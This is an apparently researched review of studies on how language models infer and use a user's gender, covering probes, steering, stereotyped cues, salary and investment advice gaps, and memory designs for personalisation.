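probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀))

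On the other 480 conversations, the probe for the best layer was right 94% of the time. This shows that the activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers changed the activations while the model answered 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they pushed the activations towards "male" for one answer and "female" for another by adding a multiple of a probe's weights in ten of the layers. GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was which for 93% of the questions, compared with about half expected from guessing. The weights came from a second set of probes, trained on the end of the user's own message. When the researchers used weights from the first set, which predicted gender slightly better, GPT-4 was right for 80% of the questions.

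Nineteen people, 11 of them women, then used a chatbot with a display of these readings and asked it about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They could also change the gender setting themselves. Three found they got more detailed answers when they set it to male. One woman who preferred the answers for men said "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". Another asked the chatbot why it hadn't recommended hiking when she "was a girl". Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, but most wanted to see it anyway. The group was small and consisted mainly of students and researchers, so these examples don't establish how common such reactions are.

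The training conversations are a weakness of this probe. The researchers told the models to make each conversation reflect the user's gender, and the models often used stereotyped topics to do it. A probe trained on such conversations could learn to detect the topic of clothes rather than the user's gender. That might be why it classified the man who asked about outfits as female, although the model also suggested dresses, which fits that classification.

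### One introduction against six rounds of conversation

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built conversations from templates to separate what users say about themselves from the topics they raise. A simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating a gender ("Hello, I am a man"), and then asks for advice in six further rounds. Each round mentions a food, a drink, a hobby or a character trait. The items are neutral, such as bread or watching films, or stereotyped, such as beer for men and clothing design for women. Most of the stereotyped items came from 141 social science articles. In some conversations, the topics clash with the stated gender.

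The study covers gender, race, age and socio-economic status across 14,000 conversations. Non-binary appears only as a stated gender, because the researchers found no stereotyped items for non-binary users. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers checked each model after the introduction and after one, three and six more rounds. They used a probe with an extra "no information" class, trained only on introductions so that it couldn't learn to associate topics with a gender. They also compared the probabilities of words such as "female" and "male" after "I think the gender of this user is". They then asked "What is my gender?" and made five indirect requests, such as asking for a third-person story about the user's favourite hobby. They kept none of these checks in the conversation.

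When the user had not stated a gender and the topics were neutral, the probe nearly always returned "no information" for Llama and OLMo. For Gemma, it classified 61% of users as male and 36% as female by the sixth round. Stereotypically female topics raised Gemma's female share to 93%, and stereotypically male topics raised its male share to 72%. The topics had less effect on Llama, for which the probe classified 20% of users as female after female topics and 11% as male after male ones, both up from almost zero.

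Gemma leaned male in neutral conversations, but this may not be a real default, because its word probabilities favoured "female" in about three quarters of the same conversations.

### Did the cues outweigh the stated gender?

The next table shows the results after six rounds of topics that clashed with the user's stated gender. Each cell gives the percentage for the stated gender, then the percentage for the gender associated with the topics. "Answers" means answers that mentioned only the given gender, including by a pronoun, in response to the indirect requests.

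| Stated gender and topics | Gemma, probe | Gemma, answers | Llama, probe | Llama, answers | OLMo, probe | OLMo, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, male topics | 69 / 29 | 41 / 8 | 55 / 39 | 54 / 6 | 2 / 6 | 26 / 18 |
| Man, female topics | 56 / 41 | 46 / 9 | 61 / 29 | 63 / 3 | 42 / 0 | 32 / 6 |
| Non-binary, female topics | 37 / 60 | 31 / 26 | 89 / 1 | 69 / 1 | 31 / 0 | 60 / 2 |
| Non-binary, male topics | 27 / 56 | 27 / 23 | 77 / 20 | 69 / 6 | 19 / 13 | 61 / 18 |

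In the probe results, the cues clearly outweighed the stated gender only for non-binary users of Gemma. For women using OLMo, the figures for both the cues and the stated gender were very small. For men and women using Gemma and Llama, the stated gender outweighed the cues, but the probe still gave the wrong gender for 29% to 41% of users. The word probabilities suggest that the cues had a stronger effect in some cases. For example, when men discussed female topics with Llama, the probabilities favoured "female" 69% of the time.

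Once a user has said he is a man, his interest in clothing design should hardly matter. Suppose one user in a thousand misstates their gender, and this user raises six topics that are each twice as common among women. The odds that he is a man are still about 1,000 to 2⁶, or 16 to 1. A system that weighed the evidence this way would classify every such user as male, but with Gemma, the probe classified only 56% of them as male.

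Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that stereotyped topics can overwrite a stated gender in all three models. But the models' answers still mentioned the stated gender more often than the other in all twelve combinations. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often than it did on neutral topics, by 8 to 20 percentage points. OLMo's wrong-gender rate of 18% on male topics was almost the same on neutral topics, so the cues didn't cause it.

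Llama's direct answers are further evidence that the information was still available. When women who had discussed stereotypically male topics asked "What is my gender?", Llama answered correctly 98% of the time, even though the probe classified only 55% of them as female. Its score for non-binary users was zero, partly because Llama tended to explain that non-binary means neither female nor male, and the keyword count treated that as a mixed answer.

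The models sometimes didn't use the gender a user had stated. The researchers read a sample of answers to users who had stated a gender, and found that all three models split their advice on what to wear to a black-tie wedding into sections for men and for women. Such an answer suits either gender, but the user gains nothing from having stated theirs.

Stereotyped topics affected the probe's readings of race more strongly, at least in Gemma. When users said they were white and then discussed topics associated with Asian, Black or Hispanic people, the probe classified them as the stereotyped group in 59% to 68% of conversations and as white in only 32% to 39%, but Gemma's answers named the stereotyped group in at most 7%. Stereotyped topics usually had less effect when users had stated their age or socio-economic status instead of their race.

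### How far can the probe be trusted?

A probe trained only on introductions may not work well on a conversation about miso soup and hobbies. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with similar probes for 13 user attributes, including gender. Their F1 scores, averaged over the possible values of each attribute, were 0.98 to 0.99 on new messages that stated the attribute, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7.

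This test counted the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user as correct, because the researchers wanted to know what the model infers, not who the user is. The result weakens the claim that a stated gender fades from a model's activations. OLMo's probe, for example, read the stated gender in every conversation after the introduction but in only 44% after six neutral rounds. Some of that drop may have occurred because the probe stopped working.

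Newer models also rely on stereotypes, and this tendency doesn't depend on probes. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) reports that frontier models correctly inferred a user's preferences from past conversations 49% of the time when the preferences fitted a common stereotype, but only 33% when they went against one. The models correctly distinguished the user's preferences from other people's in only 17.5% of the cases that tested this. A woman who often asks about her husband's hobbies could therefore give a model misleading cues without saying anything about herself.

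### Correcting the model from inside

Neplenbroek and colleagues also used the probes to restore the stated gender. They multiplied the weights for that gender by a fixed factor and added them to the activations in ten layers before the model answered. After this change, Gemma's answers mentioned the stated gender far more often:

| Stated gender and topics | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, male topics | 41% | 69% |
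| Man, female topics | 46% | 81% |
| Non-binary, female topics | 31% | 76% |
| Non-binary, male topics | 27% | 73% |

Too large a factor ruins the text. In one example, a story about a man's hobby broke down into endless repetition of a phrase about a "son". The method also requires the software to know which gender the user stated. The software could instead repeat that information in the prompt, but the study didn't compare the two approaches.

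For users who had not stated a gender, the researchers pushed the models towards "no information". This helped Gemma slightly. After stereotypically female topics, the share of answers that mentioned only a woman fell from 40% to 35% in Gemma but rose from 21% to 25% in Llama.

Editing one attribute can also change others. Holmov and colleagues' own method changed Llama's multiple-choice answers about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, but it also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time. An edit meant to correct a user's gender might therefore alter what the model infers about their education or age.

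### A job as a cue to gender

A user's job can suggest a gender even if the user never states one. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4. The requests didn't give the user's gender, but they gave a job that people associate with men or with women. Oestreicher-Singer told Calcalist, in *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist*, that the researchers matched the jobs by salary. For example, a preschool teacher and a construction worker were both 30, earned $41,000 a year and had $150,000 to invest.

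GPT-4 suggested riskier alternative investments to 44% of users with stereotypically male jobs and 20% of those with stereotypically female jobs. It was twice as likely to advise users with stereotypically male jobs to start a business. It more often told those with stereotypically female jobs to pay off debts or buy insurance, and it used simpler, more commanding language with them.

Jobs also differ in ways other than gender and salary. A construction worker or web developer can easily become self-employed, while a preschool teacher usually needs premises and a licence, so the advice to start a business might reflect the job itself rather than its gender stereotype. The researchers found no significant difference between men's and women's own investment preferences, but preferences could still differ between people in different jobs. They could have separated the two explanations by stating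 the user's gender, as in "I am a man and I work as a preschool teacher".

### "I am a man" in a woman's request

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of a stated gender against the user's own writing. About 950 Americans wrote requests for advice on spending, saving and investing, and 83% of the requests did not reveal the writer's gender. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to those requests and sent them to GPT-5.2, so some women's requests said the writer was a man and some men's said the writer was a woman.

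The table shows how each combination of writer and label changed the share of savings that GPT-5.2 recommended putting into diversified stock funds, compared with a request written by a man and labelled as a man's. The researchers' model assumes that the effects of the writer and the label can be added together.

| | Labelled "I am a man" | Labelled "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 | −0.54 points |
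| Written by a woman | −0.96 points | −1.50 points |

What the person wrote had nearly twice as large an effect as the gender label, so changing the label did not cancel it. Much of the effect of the writing may be justified, because men mentioned stocks more often, while women more often asked about debt and safe investments, and a good adviser would respond to that. The label's effect is harder to defend, because the rest of the request stayed the same.

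The label's effect is small compared with chance variation. When the researchers repeated an identical request five times, the recommended share of stocks typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation). But unlike chance, the label always shifts the average in the same direction. In *The Worth of a "Wo"*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) found a larger gap of 1.8 points across 33 models when they changed only "man" to "woman". Giving more information about the investor narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

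### Writing style as a cue

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied wording that women use more often than men on average, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" instead of "I". They had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two versions, one with these features and one without. Three annotators judged that 95% of a sample of the rewrites still asked for the same thing as the original.

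Four models answered both versions. Replies to the wording associated with women were generally plainer and easier to read, and GPT-4's were also less formal for all three kinds of document. The replies didn't differ in politeness, even though one version of the requests was far more polite. The paper also describes replies to the wording associated with women as shorter, but word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails.

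Part of the difference may come from text outside the email. In the paper's example, the assistant answers a direct request with the email straight away, but when the request begins "Let's compose an email together", it writes a friendly introduction before the draft. Such an introduction would make the whole reply less formal without making the email worse.

Van Koevering and Field argue that models aren't simply copying the style of the request, because a feature of the request, such as readability, explained at most 34% of the variation in that feature of the replies. But replies vary for many reasons, so copying could explain a small share of all the variation and still account for most of the gap between the two versions.

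It is also unclear whether gender is involved in the effect. When the researchers told GPT-4 to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, the name made virtually no difference. In a small Llama model, a probe could distinguish the two styles 99% of the time but could identify the gender of the name only 72% of the time. The researchers suggest that models may treat the style as a stand-in for gender, yet they also report that the model seems to represent the two largely separately. If the model responds to the hedging rather than to gender, a man who hedges will get the same plain reply, and a woman won't change hers by stating her gender, though she could ask for a formal email.

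The rewritten requests also contain more hedges and tag questions than is normal. In the real chats that the requests came from, about 5% of sentences contained a hedge, and fewer than 1% had a tag question.

### Does a correction last through a long chat?

No study appears to have corrected a model's mistake about gender partway through a chat and then tracked what happened. The conversations by Neplenbroek and colleagues come closest, but the user states a gender at the start, before the model has made a mistake.

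Those conversations suggest that a statement can lose influence even if nothing contradicts it. Over six neutral rounds, the share of indirect answers that mentioned the stated gender fell from 71% to 55% for Gemma, from 74% to 65% for Llama and from 71% to 44% for OLMo. Across the four attributes, the models mostly stopped mentioning the user's group rather than switching to another. That may do no harm in a story about the user, but a user who asks about a haircut could get the default answer again.

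A correction comes later than an introduction, so it is closer to the next request, but the assistant's mistake also stays in the conversation. An assistant that has written three paragraphs about "his" joke will process those words again, along with the correction, each time it replies. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to remove this complication, using five-turn conversations in which only the user's cues change and the assistant's replies stay the same.

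Research on other kinds of mistake gives some reason to doubt that an assistant will accept a correction about gender. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a GPT model kept its wrong answers to answerable questions 72% to 73% of the time after the user queried them. A correction such as "She's a woman" is stronger than a query such as "Are you sure?", though, because it supplies the right answer.

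*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) looked at activations instead, and found that they shifted steadily in one direction during one long conversation. Adding a final exchange, in which the user asked the model to review its replies and the model criticised them, only partly reversed the shift. If the representation of a user's gender behaves the same way, a single correction would immediately weaken the earlier assumption but not remove it, and further stereotyped topics could strengthen it again.

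The gender setting in the dashboard study avoids this problem because the software reapplies it to every answer. One participant strongly preferred clicking a control to repeating the same personal details in long prompts.

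## Six ways of telling a model the user's gender, and what each changes

Researchers who study how models respond to a user's gender often use only one cue, such as a name or a statement, and then draw conclusions about gender in general. Two studies from January 2026 compared several cues on the same questions and found that the choice of cue can determine whether a difference between women and men appears, and sometimes its direction.

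### The same questions under six cues

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of cue, each in two versions. The first two, a stated gender and a name, appeared either in the system prompt (text that the software places before the conversation) or in the user's own message. The third was an earlier conversation that never mentioned the user's gender. It came either from PRISM, a collection of real chats whose participants had reported their gender in a survey, or from a model playing a user.

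Each cue had five variants, such as five names or five conversations. The names came from North Carolina's voter register, and about 90% of the people with each name had the same gender.

The researchers asked 1,666 questions of seven models: GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The questions covered eight tasks: salaries, medical symptoms, legal problems, government benefits, politics, medical claims to label true or false, personal disputes, and requests to write about political issues. Only the last task allowed free-form answers.

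| Cue | Example or source | Women's recommended salary minus men's, per year | Tasks with a significant difference between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in the system prompt | "The user is female" | −$772 | 1 of 8 |
| Gender in the user's message | "I am female" | −$835 | 3 of 8 |
| History written by a person | PRISM chats | −$43 | 0 of 8 |
| History written by a model | Invented chats | −$29 | 1 of 8 |
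| Name in the system prompt | "The user's name is …" | −$56 | 0 of 8 |
| Name in the user's message | "My name is …" | −$243 | 0 of 8 |

### What salary should I ask for?

In one of the 100 salary questions, the user has an offer to work as an education coordinator at a children's museum in St. Paul, Minnesota. The user has a degree in education and three years' experience teaching science, and asks what starting salary to request. The model must answer with only a number in US dollars. Nothing in the question justifies recommending different amounts to a woman and a man.

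When the user's gender was stated, the models recommended salaries about $800 a year lower for women than for men, which is 1% of an $80,000 salary. With a history or a name in the system prompt, the gap was below $60. None of the six gaps was statistically significant, so they don't establish that the models advise women to ask for less.

These results don't rule out a gap either. Weeber and colleagues compared all the women's answers with all the men's, mixing jobs and models, so the large differences in pay between jobs counted as noise. Comparing the woman's and the man's answers to each job offer could have detected a smaller gap.

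In the same test, stating the user's age had a clear effect. The models recommended $7,849 less to people aged 18 to 34 than to people aged 55 or over, a significant gap, even though the question already gave the user's experience. When the message instead contained a name typical of the user's age group, the gap was $58, so a test that used only names would have missed the effect.

### Differences that appear under one cue and not another

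Some gender differences outside salary advice were significant. The personal disputes came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers removed notes such as "(23F)" from the posts and counted an answer as correct if it matched the forum's verdict. When the user's message stated the gender, the models were correct 3 percentage points less often for women than for men. When the system prompt stated it, the difference was 1.1 points. With the other four cues, the difference was at most 0.3 points and not significant.

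On questions about government benefits, the models answered yes to women 2.4 points more often than to men when the message stated the user's gender, but 1.2 points less often with a conversation history written by a model. Both differences were significant, but the second is less convincing because it rests on five conversations for each gender, and one unusual conversation could affect the answers to all 100 questions.

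Non-binary users stood out more than women did. When the message stated the user's gender, results for non-binary users differed significantly from those for men, women or both in six of the eight tasks. In the Reddit disputes, the models were right 7.1 points less often for non-binary users than for men. The name cues can't test this, because the researchers had to use unisex names for non-binary users, and many men and women also have those names.

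A statement in the user's message may have a stronger effect because it is closer to the question. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that models treat it as a request for a tailored answer. Some of their wordings encourage this reading, such as "As a female individual:" directly before the question. They note that an earlier study found more bias when the information was in the system prompt, so which placement has the stronger effect may depend on the test.

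They consider real conversations the most realistic cue and warn that explicit statements may exaggerate how much models personalise in practice. That is reasonable for users who never mention their gender, but an explicit statement is also realistic when the assistant has the user's gender in memory.

A bias can also appear when a name suggests a trait but not when the trait is stated. In this study, that happened for age and ethnicity but not for women and men. For example, stating an age had no significant effect on how well the models judged medical claims, but their accuracy was 0.7 points lower with names typical of people aged 18 to 34 than with names typical of people aged 35 to 54. For gender, the closest case is Van Koevering and Field's finding that a writing style associated with women changed GPT-4's replies while a woman's name did not. The low rate of stereotyped answers in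 OpenAI's name study is also a result about names, so it doesn't show what ChatGPT would do with a stored line that states the user's gender.

### Testing with a line of memory

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, imitated an assistant's memory. Before a request for advice, they put a line such as "MEMORY: User is a female" or a similar line giving a name, a format they took from OpenAI's name study. In other versions, the request followed a real conversation. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and legal problems.

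The three tasks and three models make nine combinations. In eight of them, one gender cue produced higher figures for women and another produced higher figures for men, by more than chance would explain. Most of the differences were small. If a man is advised to ask for $80,000, the ratios for the salary task give these amounts for a woman:

| Model | Cue least favourable to women | Cue most favourable to women |
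|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $79,920 | $80,560 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $78,080 | $80,560 |
| OLMo 2 7B | $78,080 | $80,320 |

A study of Llama that used only one cue could therefore report that the model costs women nearly $2,000 a year or that it slightly favours them, depending on the cue.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate how often a single cue would mislead. For each combination, they took the conclusion that most cues supported and counted the cues that disagreed. For gender, 14 of 62 disagreed (22.6%). They describe this as getting the direction of the difference wrong, but the count also includes cues that showed no difference when most showed one. The majority can also be wrong, so 22.6% measures disagreement rather than error. The name cues never disagreed with the majority on gender.

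They conclude that a result from one kind of cue describes a model's response to that cue, and shouldn't be presented as its general response to women or men. They recommend using several cues that real users give, reporting each separately, and checking what else each one changes. Adding a conversation, for example, lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on which collection the conversation came from, and made its tone far more positive. The names and conversations came from Black and White Americans, so some of the apparent effects of gender may depend on race.

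The two January studies seem to disagree about how similar the cues are. Weeber and colleagues correlated the model's raw answers and report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. A surgeon gets a higher figure than a museum coordinator under every cue, which raises the correlation regardless of the cue's effect. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer the model gave with no cue. In their main analysis, which concerned race, the correlation was then about 0.84 between names and stated labels and about 0.7 between conversations and other cues. They report similar patterns for gender. Even these figures may be too high, because any chance error in the no-cue answer affects both sets of differences being correlated.

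### The topic of an earlier chat matters more than who wrote it

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of real conversations, helps explain why the history cue behaves differently. It added questions about salaries and other matters to the end of thousands of chats by people who had reported their gender. For the PRISM chats, all three models tested recommended different salaries to different gender groups. The differences were statistically significant but only around $100, since even a small gap can be significant with so many conversations.

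Individual conversations changed the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The topic of the chat, such as a job search or travel, predicted the advice better than the user's gender or any other user characteristic. The models may also have been unable to tell who was writing. When the researchers asked a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the user's gender from a chat, its F1 score was 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always guessing the most common gender.

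Two women may therefore get different salary advice because one has been chatting about travel and the other about job hunting, and this difference can be far larger than the average gap between women and men. The January study used five conversations per gender, which is too few to average out this variation.

### Profiles that shorten the advice

In these tests, the model could answer only yes, no or a number. A profile can also change which options a longer answer includes. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers 13 models gave with and without a user profile. The profiles had ten attributes, including gender, age, job, health and emotional state.

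One test used factual questions unrelated to the user's profile. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained gross domestic product correctly to a retired police officer, then added a comparison with crime statistics "given your background". A judging model scored answers from 0 to 100, where 100 meant no irrelevant personal details. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11. With passages from earlier chats instead of a profile, every model scored about 85 or higher. The paper's examples involve jobs, money, health and family, so these scores don't measure how often models bring up gender.

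In another test, the researchers asked for advice and did find a gender difference. They closely examined two questions, about stress at work and common ways to earn extra income, with 20 profiles for each. Adding a profile reduced the number of options in the answer in 33 of the 40 cases (15 of 20 for stress and 18 of 20 for income). One teenage musician got 13% of the usual number of options.

The gender finding comes from the income question alone. The models steered women towards freelance photography and selling crafts, and were significantly less likely to suggest higher-level professional work to them. They suggested online surveys and small digital tasks more often for profiles of people aged 22 or younger, and consulting less often for profiles of people in poor health.

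The evidence that attributes such as gender drive these omissions is weaker than Wang and colleagues imply. Their profiles of women and men also differed in job, age and health, and they did not test the effect of changing gender alone. They also tested 42 income options against each attribute, so about two per attribute would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The pattern for women is more plausible because it fits a familiar stereotype, but a counterfactual test on the same question would settle whether gender causes it.

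A shorter list can also be better, since a retired teacher, for example, may not want ten ideas meant for students. Human raters scored the advice's usefulness at an average of 4.6 out of 5 without a profile and 4.5 with one, so the narrower range of ideas made little difference to their ratings.

### Can a model use gender only where it matters?

The ideal assistant would use a stored gender when suggesting haircuts and ignore it when suggesting ways to earn money. No study from 2026 appears to have tested a prompt or memory design for gender specifically, but several have tested whether assistants use other stored facts only when they are relevant.

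The simplest method is to have the model check whether it needs the user's profile and earlier chats before it answers. Wang and colleagues tried this with five models. The check removed most of the irrelevant details and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91, but it did much less to broaden advice that the profile had narrowed. GPT-5.4-mini's answers included 87% of the useful options without a profile, 39% with a profile and earlier chats, and 45% after the check. The check apparently stops a model from mentioning the user's job, but the profile still affects which options the model produces. Similarly, a prompt that only stopped the model from mentioning gender could hide the craft stereotype without removing it.

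Newer models have similar trouble with stored preferences. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same but the preference should affect only one answer. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee can afford nothing but coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. Although the prompt said to use memories only when relevant, the eight models tested used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. A stricter prompt, which distinguished between a memory being true and being applicable, lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate from 71% to 54%.

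In a multiple-choice version, the stricter prompt also made seven of the eight models use the preference less often when they should have. If the same happened with gender, more women would get the default men's haircuts despite a correct profile. Lu and colleagues left out answers that offered one option for each situation without choosing. Such an answer is the best one for many questions that depend on gender, so their test would exclude some good responses.

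Another approach changes how the software presents the memories. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, grouped them under headings such as health, finance and identity, and let a model add new headings. They tested this on *PersistBench* (2026), a set of requests paired with relevant and irrelevant memories. When the memories were in a plain list, the models used them inappropriately in about 56% of the tests for this problem. Grouping reduced this by 8.8 percentage points on average, and the models also missed useful memories slightly less often (21% instead of 23%).

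Gender may be a hard case for this method. Hannoon and colleagues found that grouping works best when a memory clearly belongs to one area of life. But gender can matter for health, clothes and grammar, so filing it under "identity" doesn't show the model which requests need it.

They also tried supplying only memories worded similarly to the request. Inappropriate use fell to 24%, but the models failed to use helpful memories 71% of the time. "The user is a woman" shares little wording with "Suggest a haircut for a round face", so this kind of filter could easily drop the one fact the answer depends on.

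A third option is to ignore memories by default. One prompt in *PersistBench* tells the model to use a memory "ONLY when it is strictly necessary to answer correctly" and never to personalise unless the user asks. *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, which found a trade-off between useful tailoring and stereotyping in speech models, has a similar rule. Such a rule would keep gender out of the income advice, but a model following it might also treat a list of men's haircuts as a complete answer and ignore the profile.

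Developers could also store less about gender and more about the individual user. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a study of cultural adaptation, found that demographic profiles made answers more stereotyped and that real chat histories partly offset this. It recommends that assistants keep a record of a user's own interactions instead of demographic labels. eBay's results with search histories are consistent with this. A note that the user wears a chin-length bob would help more with a haircut question than the label "female", and would give a model little reason to suggest crafts. Such notes wouldn't exist yet for a new user, and they wouldn't help a model choose between *encantado* and *encantada*.

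The pairs in *PairPref* could be adapted to compare these designs for gender. A researcher could keep the stored line "The user is a woman" and the request for a haircut, and change only whether the haircut is for her or her son. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests how stored preferences change later answers, and in some of its tests the model writes notes after one conversation and receives them in the next. Adding this step would make the gender test more realistic. It would also show whether the assistant had recorded the user's gender, and whether the user had stated it or the model had inferred it.
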